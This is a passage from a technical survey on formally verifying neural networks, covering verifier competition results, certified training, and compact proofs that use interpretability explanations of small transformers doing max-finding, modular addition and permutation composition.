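| The same for small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The proportions don't show how often such claims are true in general, because the people who proposed the problems chose them to be informative. For the transformers, for example, they removed images with known counterexamples and images that were easy to certify. The table does show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool certified all 18 claims about a network with 138 million parameters, though some of those claims allowed only one pixel to change. It left more than a third of the claims about tiny transformers undecided, even though these have only two or three layers and a simpler normalization step than usual.

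Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 transformer claims were true. This perfect score is weak evidence because, with the known counterexamples removed, a tool that always answered "true" would get the same score. The organizers also counted ten of ACT's answers on other problems as incorrect.

In the problems on sentences, the verifier checks only a small classifier, not the language model that turns each sentence into the list of 30 numbers the classifier reads. Each region it checks is the smallest box that contains a sentence and a set of automatically generated paraphrases, so other paraphrases may fall outside it. A counterexample may be a point in the box that corresponds to no sentence.

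Most of the regions are tiny. One set of problems covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimeter. Another standard region allows each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to change by up to 2/255 of its range. Even if a tool certified such a region around each of 10,000 test images, together they would cover only about 10^−5,539 of the space of possible images. Most of that space is meaningless noise, but practically every new photograph would lie outside the regions too.

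Verifiers contain bugs as well. The organizers counted 94 of NeuralSAT's answers and one of α,β-CROWN's as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Rounding is another source of error, since many tools assume exact arithmetic while the network runs on rounded numbers. The organizers eventually want each tool to supply a proof that a separate program can check, as in Necula's scheme for ordinary software.

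The competition also included SobolBox, a tool that relies on sampling. It tests points spread over the region, searches around the most extreme results, and reports that a property holds if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. The organizers accepted 204 of them and counted two of the tool's answers as incorrect. Its guesses were usually right on these problems, but a user could not know which ones to trust.

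### What an explanation could add

None of these verifiers uses a human-readable explanation of what a network has learned. Such an explanation would therefore help them only if it made a proof shorter, or made one possible where these methods fail.

An explanation could help by supplying a better abstract domain. Someone who notices that ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is |x| can give the tool an exact rule for |x|, and intervals then give the right answer at once. Xie and Alanwar's choice of disks similarly depends on knowing that the update rotates the state, but they could read this from the layer's formula without knowing what the network uses the rotation for.

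The same function can also be easy or hard to verify depending on how a network computes it. *ReluSplitter*, a program whose output the competition used, rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes proofs harder. An explanation could help reverse this by identifying a simpler network, provided that a checker could prove the two networks equivalent.

An explanation might also suggest which cases to check, as with Hilton's circuit. In the example with g, splitting on the signs of x + y and x − y gives an exact answer, whereas splitting y at zero only lowers the bound from 3 to about 2.67.

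General tools often do well without such help, though. One set of problems uses networks that choose among a list of linear functions in a known way. Its proposer wanted to compare general verifiers with fast algorithms designed specifically for such networks. Five general tools solved all 32 problems, but these networks have only two inputs, which makes it practical to divide up the whole input region.

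The same is true of the safety certificates for controllers. Three tools settled all 12 claims over the entire state space, but each state is only two to six numbers. For text, where nobody can try every token sequence, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that practical verification needs a domain with a compact symbolic description, such as all sequences that match a certain pattern. An explanation could help if it established that only a few features of a prompt affect the answer, because a tool could then analyze those features instead of every prompt.

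Networks trained to be certifiable are a useful test of how much explanations could add. Their training penalizes loose bounds as well as wrong answers, so the network learns to compute in a way that the verifier can handle. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained like this. For each one, α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. The last column is what remains after subtracting the certified and undecided images from those the network classifies correctly:

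| Images and largest pixel change | Network | Correct | Certified | Undecided | Correct but refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 20.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 21.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 11.0% |
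| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 9.5% |

A better proof method, whether or not it used an explanation, could at most turn the undecided images into certified ones. For the first network, that would raise the certified share from 66.0% to 72.6%. It could not certify the next 10.9%, because the tool has already shown that a small change to these images makes the network's answer wrong. At a pixel change of 8/255, almost all the missing certificates are missing because the claims are false, and a better proof method could add only 1.3 percentage points. The improvement could be largest for the wide network at 2/255, which is slightly more accurate than the standard one but has a lower certified share because the verifier ran out of time on more images.

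Training for certification can also produce guarantees for inputs of unlimited length. Xie and Alanwar trained small text classifiers to have certificates that remain valid however many times a slightly altered passage is repeated before the document. On one task, minGRU models kept accuracy above 80% in every training run and had almost as many certificates as when nothing preceded the document. With the same training, Mamba's accuracy fell below 78% in two of three runs. The certificates were derived from the mathematical form of the state update and did not require an explanation of how the models classified documents.

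Unlike explanation, this approach has the drawback of changing the network. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers get more than 95% of images right, compared with about 84% for the first network in the table. An explanation could leave the more accurate network unchanged, but it could not certify false claims about it. Such claims can be common even after training against attacks. The sentence classifiers were trained this way on the same sort of boxes that the verifiers checked, and 61% of the claims about them were still false.

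## Proving accuracy for a transformer that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues used their networks, which find the largest of four numbers, to test whether an explanation of how a transformer works can shorten a proof about its behavior on all inputs. Four numbers is the longest sequence for which they could feasibly run every input, so they could compare each proved bound with the exact accuracy.

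### The network and its explanation

Each network has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and its residual stream holds 32 numbers at each position. It takes the four numbers, each from 0 to 63, as input and outputs its answer at the last position. The 151 networks started from different random seeds, and each trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs.

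Without an MLP, the logits are a simple sum. If we ignore position for now, the logit of an answer z is

logit(z) = D(x₄, z) + a₁C(x₁, z) + a₂C(x₂, z) + a₃C(x₃, z) + a₄C(x₄, z).

Here x₁ to x₄ are the input numbers and a₁ to a₄ are their shares of the attention, which add up to 1. D, C and S are 64 × 64 tables. D holds what the last number contributes directly, C holds what attending to a number contributes, and S holds a score for each pairing of a possible last number with a number in the sequence. A number's share of the attention is proportional to e raised to its score. Two smaller tables hold the effects of position. All five tables can be computed from the weights without running the network.

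The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A singular value decomposition of S supports the claim about attention. It writes S as a sum of simpler tables, each made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row of numbers, and the singular values measure the sizes of these tables. On average, the largest singular value was about 7,800 and the second largest about 13, so a single column and row describe S almost completely. The column is nearly constant, so the last number has little effect on the scores. The row rises steadily, so larger numbers get higher scores. The score increases by about 1.236 from one number to the next, which gives each number about 3.4 (e^1.236) times the attention of the number just below it.

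The evidence about copying comes from C. On average, full attention to a number raises that number's logit by 21.7 more than it raises another number's. The entries of D are much smaller, averaging about 2.5 in size.

These averages give a rough idea of which inputs are hard. In the sequence 10, 20, 50, 30, nearly all the attention goes to 50, which leads by about 21.7. In 50, 50, 51, 50, the number 51 gets only 53% of the attention, and the three 50s share the other 47%. The lead of 51 over 50 is then about (0.534 − 0.466) × 21.7 = 1.5, which the direct contribution of the last number could outweigh.

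### A proof that considers three numbers at a time

Gross and colleagues estimate that the brute-force proof takes 2^47 arithmetic operations, or about 140 trillion. They measure a proof's length by the number of operations it takes.

Their next proof groups the inputs. Let m be the largest number in a sequence and z a wrong answer. Give each number in the sequence a weight w, which is e raised to its score, and a value v = C(number, z) − C(number, m), which measures how much attending to it favors z. Attention then contributes

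(sum of all w × v) / (sum of all w)

to z's lead over m. This is a weighted average of the values, so it can't exceed the largest of them. But that bound is useless here, because it allows all the attention to go to a wrong number and none to m. It would prove an accuracy of 0%.

A finer argument works. Suppose two of the positions hold x and y, and the other numbers contribute N to the top of the fraction and W to the bottom. Then

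L(x, y) = (N + w_x v_x + w_y v_y) / (W + w_x + w_y).

If both positions held x, the contribution would be L(x, x) = (N + 2w_x v_x) / (W + 2w_x), and L(y, y) has the same form. The numerators of L(x, x) and L(y, y) add up to twice the numerator of L(x, y), and their denominators add up to twice its denominator. So L(x, y) is a weighted average of the other two and can't exceed the larger of them. For example, let N = −80 and W = 8, and let x have weight 2 and value 6 while y has weight 1 and value 12. Then L(x, x) is −4.67, L(y, y) is −5.60 and L(x, y) is −5.09.

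So if z loses when both positions hold x and when both hold y, it also loses when one holds x and the other holds y. Gross and colleagues call a sequence pure if it contains only its largest number, its last number and at most one other number. To certify the sequence 10, 30, 50, 20, they check 10, 10, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20. If the network is right on both by a margin large enough to cover the effects of position, it is also right on the original.

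The proof handles position by assuming the worst case. It shows that only two orderings of a pure sequence need checking, then adds the most harmful direct contribution that any position could make. There may be no real sequence that combines these effects, but assuming that one does can only lower the accuracy bound.

This leaves 178,816 combinations of the largest number, the last number, the third number and how often the third number appears. The count grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so the proof is called the cubic proof.

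The proof turns the checks into a bound by counting sequences. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and the other two positions hold numbers below 50. If 45 of the 50 possible values for those two positions pass the check, the proof certifies 3 × 45² = 6,075 sequences out of 3 × 50² = 7,500, where the 3 counts the places the 50 can go. Any sequence containing one of the five values that failed counts as an error, even if the network gets it right.

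On average, the cubic proof certified 95.31% of inputs with about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force. It uses only part of the explanation, namely the separate paths through the network and the small effect of position. It looks up the entries of S, C and D instead of assuming any pattern in them.

### Shorter proofs through pessimal ablation

Pessimal ablation gives part of a network the value that hurts performance most. If the network still gives the right answer, it would do so whatever that part's true value is. The cubic proof uses this only for position. The subcubic proofs use it for much more of the network to avoid checking three numbers together.

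They rely on the steep rise in attention. In the network the researchers studied most closely, full attention to a smaller number could typically add about 43 to a wrong answer's lead. But a number that is one less than the largest gets about a third as much attention as the largest, which reduces its effect to about 13. The effect is 1.1 for a number three less than the largest and 0.3 for a number four less. The exact values of the smaller numbers therefore hardly matter, as long as none is close to the largest.

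The proof sets a gap g and treats all numbers at least g below the largest as a group. It combines the most harmful value in the group with the most harmful attention score, even if they belong to different numbers. If the network would still output the largest number, the proof certifies every sequence whose smaller numbers all come from that group. It counts a sequence as an error if any smaller number is within less than g of the largest. Gaps are typically between 1 and 5, and the proof counts about 6.9% of sequences as errors this way.

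Finding good gaps can take a lot of computation, and the researchers' simple search took longer than brute force. But the proof only needs to contain the gaps and a check that they work. As with loop invariants, the computation needed to check a guess doesn't include the computation used to find it.

Assuming the worst about each part separately can waste a lot of the margin. Suppose the margin is f(x, y) + g(y, z), where all three variables are 0 or 1, and

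f(x, y) = 10y + x − 0.5, g(y, z) = −10y + z.

The true minimum of the sum is −0.5. Minimizing f and g separately gives −0.5 and −10, for a total of −10.5. This bound is far too low because it sets y to 0 in f and to 1 in g. The paper's "mean+diff" trick moves the part of f that depends only on y into g. The average of f over x is 10y. Adding this to g leaves z, whose minimum is 0, and what remains of f is x − 0.5, whose minimum is −0.5. The total is −0.5, which equals the true minimum. The trick always gives a valid lower bound, and the bound is close to the true minimum when f varies little with x.

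Some proofs also avoid computing all of S or D. S is the product of four matrices, and multiplying them takes a lot of computation when the vocabulary is large. These proofs instead use a low-rank approximation, which keeps only the few largest components of a matrix decomposition, and bound the error from dropping the rest. The most compressed proofs compute this bound from the separate matrices, without multiplying the dropped parts together.

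In total, Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on each network. These are the average results for the main ones:

| Proof | Share of inputs certified | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2^47 |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2^25 |
| Subcubic | 0.702 | 2^21 |
| Subcubic without mean+diff | 0.349 | 2^21 |
| Low-rank attention scores | 0.675 | 2^22 |
| Low-rank direct contribution | 0.633 | 2^21 |
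| Both low-rank | 0.610 | 2^21 |
| Most compressed attention scores | 0.316 | 2^21 |
| Most compressed scores and direct contribution | 0.283 | 2^21 |

The mean+diff trick doubles the subcubic bound with almost no extra computation. In the proofs below the subcubic one, the computation needed to handle S or D grows more slowly with the size of the network. But with 64 numbers, the network is too small for this to save any operations, so those proofs only give much weaker bounds.

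### Which inputs the proof covers

The theorem gives a lower bound on average accuracy, which the proof establishes by certifying particular inputs. A cubic bound of 0.9531 means that the network is guaranteed to be right on about 16.0 million sequences. The proof identifies these sequences, so the bound is also a worst-case guarantee for them, and someone with the results could check whether any given sequence is covered.

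Because the proof divides the inputs into groups, it also gives a bound for any other distribution over the same inputs, with each group weighted by its probability under that distribution. But if most of the probability falls on uncertified sequences, the bound will be close to zero.

The cubic proof leaves about 787,000 sequences uncertified. A network of average accuracy gets only about 13,000 sequences wrong, all of which must be among the uncertified ones. So the network gets about 98% of the uncertified sequences right, but the proof can't confirm this.

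If a network makes even one error, no proof can certify that it is correct on every input. The explanation itself doesn't cover sequences such as 3, 1, 2, 0, because the head doesn't reliably copy numbers that small.

These proofs assume exact arithmetic, as many verifiers do. Gross and colleagues think existing methods could bound the effect of rounding, but they left this to future work. They prove in detail that the cubic procedure never overstates accuracy, but their written argument for the subcubic one is only a sketch.

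### How small errors compound

The loosest bounds come from errors in the approximation of S. The researchers remove the largest pieces from the four matrices whose product is S, and the error is the product of the four remainders. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the attention, so only the largest difference between two errors in the same row matters.

In the network they studied most closely, that difference is 1.85. These are scores before the network divides them by √32, and on that scale a number scores about 7 more than the number just below it. An error of 1.85 can't change which number gets the most attention. But computing it exactly requires multiplying out all four leftover matrices, and cheaper methods give much larger bounds:

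| Method | Bound on the error |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 |
| Multiply out some of them and bound the rest | 5.67 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four | 43 |
| Bound row differences from the four separately | 97 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms of the four | 2,732 |

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It takes little computation, but here it overstates the error by a factor of almost 1,500.

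A bound of 97 equals about 14 steps of 7, so the proof can guarantee that the largest number gets more attention than a smaller one only if the two numbers differ by at least about 14. Only about 40% of sequences have every smaller number that far below the largest. The proof that used this bound certified 29% of inputs for this network, even though the true error was harmless.

The bounds grow so quickly because each one allows for the case where all the small errors add up instead of cancelling. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of terms. If a sum has 32 terms and each is +1 or −1 at random, its typical size is about √32, or 5.7, and its largest possible size is 32, about 5.7 times as large. Multiplying four matrices involves three rounds of such sums, so the worst case can exceed the typical case by a factor of about 5.7³, or 180.

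Ruling out the worst case requires a proof that the errors don't line up. The entries of the leftover matrices look like random noise, but a proof can't assume they are. Gross and colleagues found no way to get a good bound without multiplying some of the matrices. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a network.

The leftovers weren't entirely random either. When the researchers replaced their entries with random values of similar size, the largest difference averaged 1.31 with a standard deviation of about 0.13, which puts the true value of 1.85 about four standard deviations higher. The researchers suggest that training allowed larger errors for larger numbers, since a larger maximum tends to be further ahead of the next-largest number. Treating the leftovers as random would have underestimated this error by almost 30%, though 1.31 is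 still much closer to the true value than 97.

In their conference slides, Gross and colleagues list fine-tuning, sampling and heuristic arguments as possible remedies. ARC favors heuristic arguments. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Wu (2024) estimated a score of 0.99992 for a version of the task with ten numbers. The measured score was 0.99990, but the estimate came without a guarantee.

### Whether better explanations give better bounds

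If S were exactly one column times one row, the low-rank approximation would have no error. The ratio of S's first singular value to its second therefore measures how faithful this part of the explanation is. Among the 151 networks, those with a higher ratio tended to get tighter bounds from the same kind of proof.

The trend was clearest for a strategy that bounds the error using singular values. The fitted line was

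certified share / true accuracy = 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44,

with an R² of 0.41, so differences in the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. The average ratio was about 620, and an increase of 100 raised the bound by only about two percentage points. In networks trained on longer sequences, the R² for this strategy was between 0.22 and 0.42. This is modest support for the claim that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds, and it comes from small networks that all learned much the same algorithm.

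The pattern reverses across different kinds of proof, where those that use more of the explanation have looser bounds. Gross and colleagues call this a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Shorter proofs need more of the explanation, but they also replace more of the network with approximations, each of which loses some accuracy. A fair test of an explanation therefore compares proofs of similar length. By that standard the explanation was clearly useful, since the shortest proofs would have certified almost nothing without it.

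For example, a version of the proof that used only singular values to bound the direct contribution certified 0.000338% of inputs, or about 57 sequences. Of the 64 sequences that repeat a single number four times, it probably certified only those whose number the network reliably copies, which are the about 57 numbers from 7 to 63. A better way of bounding the same quantity raised the certified share to 63.3%.

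The proofs also gave some information about the networks. For example, replacing the rows of D with their average hardly changed the bound, which means the direct contribution depends little on the last number. But the researchers acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge interpretability work, treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations that researchers have found by other means. It notes that compact proofs reward accuracy through the tightness of the bound and simplicity through the length of the proof. Wu and colleagues later used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of the same networks.

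### Longer sequences and larger networks

The cubic proof becomes more useful as the input gets longer. Gross and colleagues applied the same strategies to another 604 networks, including some trained on sequences of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. Because brute force was no longer possible, they estimated the true accuracy by sampling:

| Numbers in the sequence | Estimated accuracy | Certified by the cubic proof |
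|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9990 | 0.941 |
| 10 | 0.9988 | 0.914 |
| 20 | 0.995 | 0.884 |

There are about 10^36 sequences of 20 numbers from 0 to 63. Running the model on all of them would take about 2^148 operations, which the researchers estimate is 2^70 times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Testing could therefore cover only a tiny fraction of the sequences. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guarantees a correct answer on 88% of them. The other 12% is about 10^35 sequences, so an attacker would have many inputs in which to look for errors.

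It is much less clear whether the method can work on larger networks. The cubic argument depends on a single attention layer, where the output is a weighted average plus a fixed contribution from the last number. Gross and colleagues' networks also lack the MLPs and normalization steps of ordinary language models. Even for these networks, the researchers couldn't compress the table C, and every proof multiplies it out in full, because they didn't understand in enough detail how a network with a 32-number residual stream copies 64 different numbers.

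Someone also had to write each proof strategy by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) calls this the main obstacle to using compact proofs more widely, and proposes to build the proofs from crosscoders. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of several layers at once. Given a bound on the reconstruction error at one layer, the proof gets a bound for the next by

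new error ≤ K × old error + t,

where K is the layer's Lipschitz constant and t is the error that the features introduce at that step. This is the same compounding problem again. With K = 2 and t = 0.1, an error that starts at zero could reach 102 after ten layers.

The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They got useful bounds for individual MLP layers but none for the whole model. Much of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron, so they trained crosscoders with a penalty on such overlaps. The strongest feature's average share of the total feature input to a neuron rose from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with an increase of about 20%. The errors were still too large to prove anything useful about the whole model.

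## Proofs for modular addition and group multiplication

Gross and colleagues' networks have no MLP, so their proofs didn't have to cover a layer of neurons. Later compact proofs cover small networks that do arithmetic using one layer of ReLU neurons, and some certify the network's behavior on every possible input.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and wraps around at 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113² = 12,769 possible inputs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It learned to represent each number a as a point on a circle, using the sine and cosine of wa. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is called a frequency. The network then combines the two angles through identities such as

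cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

The logit for each possible answer c is a sum of terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), which reach their maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With a single frequency, some wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and no wrong answer scores well on all of them. If the five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are 16 away from it, would score about 2.6. These scores depend only on a + b − c mod 113, so checking its 112 nonzero values is enough for all 12,769 inputs.

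That argument covers an idealized algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues used averages to show that the real network follows it. The formula explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Keeping only the key frequencies in the logits reduced the loss, the error measure that training minimizes, by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple polynomial approximations in the sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3%. But these results didn't explain how ReLU neurons, which only add and clip, produce the products in the identity.

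### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained this step for a related design. Their networks wrap around at 59, and the attention is fixed so that the two numbers always get equal weight. The MLP therefore receives the average of two points on the circle:

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2).

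This contains only half the angle w(a + b), so the MLP has to double it. Earlier researchers had run every input to confirm that the MLP does this, but they had not worked out how.

Yip and colleagues found that each neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has its own phase φ, which is an offset around the circle. The neuron's output weights have almost exactly twice that phase. Because the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, the sum over neurons approximates an integral with a known value:

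∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)).

Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the approximation. Its weights set the rectangle's width, and the height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase.

The error bound follows from the slope of the curve, which never exceeds 2. At a distance t from a neuron's phase, the curve and the top of the rectangle differ by at most 2t. Adding these differences gives a bound that doesn't involve a, b or c, so one pass through the neurons covers all 59² = 3,481 inputs.

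For the four main frequencies of the network they studied most closely, the bound was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size. Running every input showed that the true error was only 3% to 5%. Any bound below 100% is better than assuming that the layer outputs zero, so the explanation provides some information. The bound is loose mainly because neighboring rectangles overshoot and undershoot the curve, so their errors partly cancel, and the researchers had no quick way to account for this. Gross and colleagues had the same problem with their leftover matrices.

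Although this bound covers every input, it doesn't certify any answers. It omits several smaller contributions to the logits, including the path that bypasses the MLP. It would probably be too loose even if it included them. If the four frequencies have equal weight and a = b, the correct answer's logit exceeds that of the answer three away by about 3.0, on a scale where each frequency adds at most 4/3 to a logit. The errors the bound allows could reduce this gap by up to 3.7.

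Most neurons have a weak second frequency, usually twice the main one, whose small contribution matters most on the hardest inputs. When w(a − b) is close to π, the two points are on opposite sides of the circle and their average is near the center, so the main frequency w gives little information about the answer. A formula with this weakness fits the logits less well than one without it (R² of 0.86 against 0.98). Yip and colleagues traced the difference to the second frequency, which raises the correct logit in these cases.

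In 100 of the 151 trained networks, every neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. These networks had 358 main frequencies in total, and the integral was accurate to within 0.1 for 295 of them.

### Composing permutations

Wu and colleagues went further and proved bounds on accuracy. Their main task uses the group S₅, which consists of the 120 permutations of five objects, or ways to rearrange them in five places. The network receives two permutations x and y and must output xy, the result of doing y first and then x. Suppose y swaps the objects in places 1 and 2, and x swaps those in places 2 and 3. Then xy moves the object in place 1 to place 3. Unlike in addition, the order matters, since yx would move that object to place 2.

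There are 120² = 14,400 inputs. The network has 128 neurons, and its logit for an answer z is

bias(z) + the sum over neurons of u(z) × ReLU[l(x) + r(y)],

where l, r and u are tables of 120 numbers that each neuron has learned.

### Two partial explanations and a fuller one

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks compute with matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining members. For S₅, one choice is the 5 × 5 matrices that reorder five coordinates. Reordering doesn't change the sum of the coordinates, so restricting the matrices to vectors whose coordinates sum to zero gives a four-dimensional representation. This representation is irreducible, meaning it can't be split any further.

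On this account, the network looks up the matrices for x and y, multiplies them, multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes z, and adds up the diagonal entries. With the 5 × 5 matrices, this sum is the number of objects that end up where they started, which is 5 if z = xy and at most 3 otherwise. The modular addition algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. However, Chughtai and colleagues didn't explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices.

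*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead described what each neuron rules out. For example, the 24 permutations that move the object in place 1 to place 3 form a coset, which is a shifted copy of a smaller group inside the larger one. In this account, a neuron outputs zero when xy belongs to a particular coset. Otherwise it raises the logits of the permutations outside that coset relative to those inside. Enough such neurons can rule out every wrong answer. But the account doesn't specify how strongly a neuron responds when xy is outside its coset, and a weak response would leave little margin.

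Wu and colleagues found a structure that explains both sets of observations. In its simplest form, each of the five places has a fixed number, a₁ to a₅, and there is one neuron for each pair of places i and j. Write y(j) for the place to which y moves the object in place j, and x⁻¹(i) for the place from which x moves an object to place i. The neuron's activation is

ReLU[a at x⁻¹(i) − a at y(j)],

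and the neuron lowers the logit of every z that moves the object in place j to place i, relative to the other answers.

If xy moves the object in place j to place i, then x⁻¹(i) and y(j) are the same place, so the difference is zero and the neuron is inactive. No active neuron therefore lowers the correct answer's logit. Any wrong z moves five objects to five places, and each move has its own neuron. Each of a₁ to a₅ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign in the five differences, so they add up to zero. If the five numbers are all different, at least one difference isn't zero. Since the differences add up to zero, at least one must then be positive, which lowers z's logit. The correct answer's logit is therefore higher than any other by at least the smallest gap between two of the numbers. With the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the margin is 1 on all 14,400 inputs.

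In the paper's version, the places are five evenly spaced points in the four-dimensional representation, and the five numbers are their positions along one direction. Trained networks combine several such circuits, some with more points. They may also include a small circuit that tracks whether a permutation takes an odd or even number of swaps.

This structure also explains Chughtai and colleagues' puzzling finding that networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another. The first needs a set of only 5 points, and therefore 25 neurons, while the second needs 10 points and 100 neurons.

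### A verifier that builds an idealized network

The verifier receives the network's weights and a set of labels that assign each neuron to a representation and a pair of points. It checks that the labels are consistent with each other and uses them to build the idealized network. It then counts the inputs on which the idealized network's margin exceeds a bound on the distance between the two networks' logits.

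Because of symmetry, the verifier can find the margin by running the idealized network on a single input. In this network, the logit of z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which leaves every object in place exactly when z = xy. Changing the input therefore only rearranges the 120 logits, and the correct answer's logit stays the same.

The real network is only approximately symmetric, so the verifier has to consider each input when it bounds the distance. Comparing all 120 logits for each input would take as long as brute force. The verifier instead adds three quantities that together limit the error in every logit:

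- the largest error in any answer's output weights, times the size of the neurons' activations;
- the size of the largest idealized output weights, times the error in the activations;
- the largest error in the biases.

It then adds the exact error in the correct answer's logit, which takes roughly as much work as computing a few logits rather than 120.

The saving in practice was much smaller than a factor of 120. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, and brute force took 2.20. The verifier also still goes through every input pair, which would be impractical for permutations of ten objects, with about 10¹³ pairs. Wu and colleagues derive a looser bound that treats x and y separately to avoid this, but their reported results use the tighter one.

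These times don't include finding the labels. The researchers automated this step, but one part was fragile, so they ran it several times for each network and kept the labels that gave the best bound. The result is still valid because the verifier is sound.

### Results on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ from different random starting points. They also wrote a verifier for the coset account. The verifier assumes the worst case for everything the account leaves unspecified.

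| Method | Networks | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | All 100 | 100% |
| New explanation | All 100 | 50.4% |
| New explanation | The 55 that fit it | 91.7% |
| Coset account | All 100 | 0% |

For most networks, the new explanation gave a bound near either 100% or 0%. This is expected when the idealized margin is the same on every input, because an error bound that exceeds the margin on one input often exceeds it on most of the others. For 45 of the networks, the bound was at least 95%.

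In the paper's example network, the distance was below the margin on every input, so the bound was 100%. The explanation therefore certified a trained network on its entire domain, which Gross and colleagues' proofs did not do. Brute force could already do this in about two seconds, so the result matters as a demonstration of the method. A bound of 95% is a much weaker worst-case claim, because the network could still be wrong on up to 720 inputs.

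### What a poor bound means

The networks with poor bounds were still accurate, so the problem was in the explanation or the proof. Wu and colleagues found that many of these networks departed from the explanation in one of two ways. In some, the fixed numbers differed from neuron to neuron, which breaks the symmetry argument. These networks also tended to have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a worse solution. Other networks lacked neurons for some pairs of points. The researchers suspect that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as Yip and colleagues' networks approximate an integral.

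Together, the two departures account for the other 45 networks. Since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%, those 45 contributed almost nothing to the overall average. The researchers therefore learned from the failed proofs that they didn't understand nearly half of their networks, even though every network had the patterns described in the two earlier accounts.

But a poor bound can also come from a clumsy proof. About ten of the 55 networks that fit the explanation had bounds below 95%. The same explanation gave excellent bounds on accuracy, but when Wu and colleagues used it to bound the loss, they got no meaningful result. They expect better loss bounds to need new techniques.

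The coset account's score of 0% is ambiguous for the same reason. Wu and colleagues prove that a stricter version of the account would guarantee perfect accuracy, but the trained networks don't match that version closely. They also acknowledge that their coset verifier may make unnecessarily harsh assumptions, so a better proof might get a bound above 0% from the coset account. A high bound isn't ambiguous in this way, because a sound verifier's bound can't exceed the network's true accuracy.

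### Interventions that could not tell the explanations apart

Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with causal interventions, in which they changed part of a network and measured the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated these on 128 networks that add numbers and wrap around at 53. Because 53 is prime, this group contains no smaller groups except the trivial one, so the coset account can't apply. The results were nonetheless very similar:

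| Change to the network | Accuracy, addition | Accuracy, S₅ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 99.99% |
| Swap the tables for x and y | 3.85% | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of both tables | 99.69% | 100% |
| Reverse the sign of the table for x only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 99.88% | 100% |

Wu and colleagues can explain the last row without cosets. ReLU(t) equals t/2 + |t|/2, and in their formula the t/2 parts add up to zero. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value therefore roughly doubles the useful signal.

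Different results from these interventions could have refuted the coset account. But the results were the same in networks where the account is false, so they provide little evidence that it is true. The compact proof was a harder test because the explanation had to account for the margin on particular inputs.

### Other groups and larger models

The explanation covers fewer networks on other groups. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the 24 permutations of four objects and 100 on the 60 permutations of five objects that take an even number of swaps. They obtained useful bounds for some networks in each set, but 48% of the first set and 78% of the second did not fit the explanation. Groups that need many points relative to their size were more likely to produce networks with missing pairs.

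Networks that learn the same task can require different proofs. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that researchers found different circuits for modular addition when they changed the training settings. A verifier written for one circuit would still be sound on a network that uses a different one, but it might not be able to certify anything about that network.

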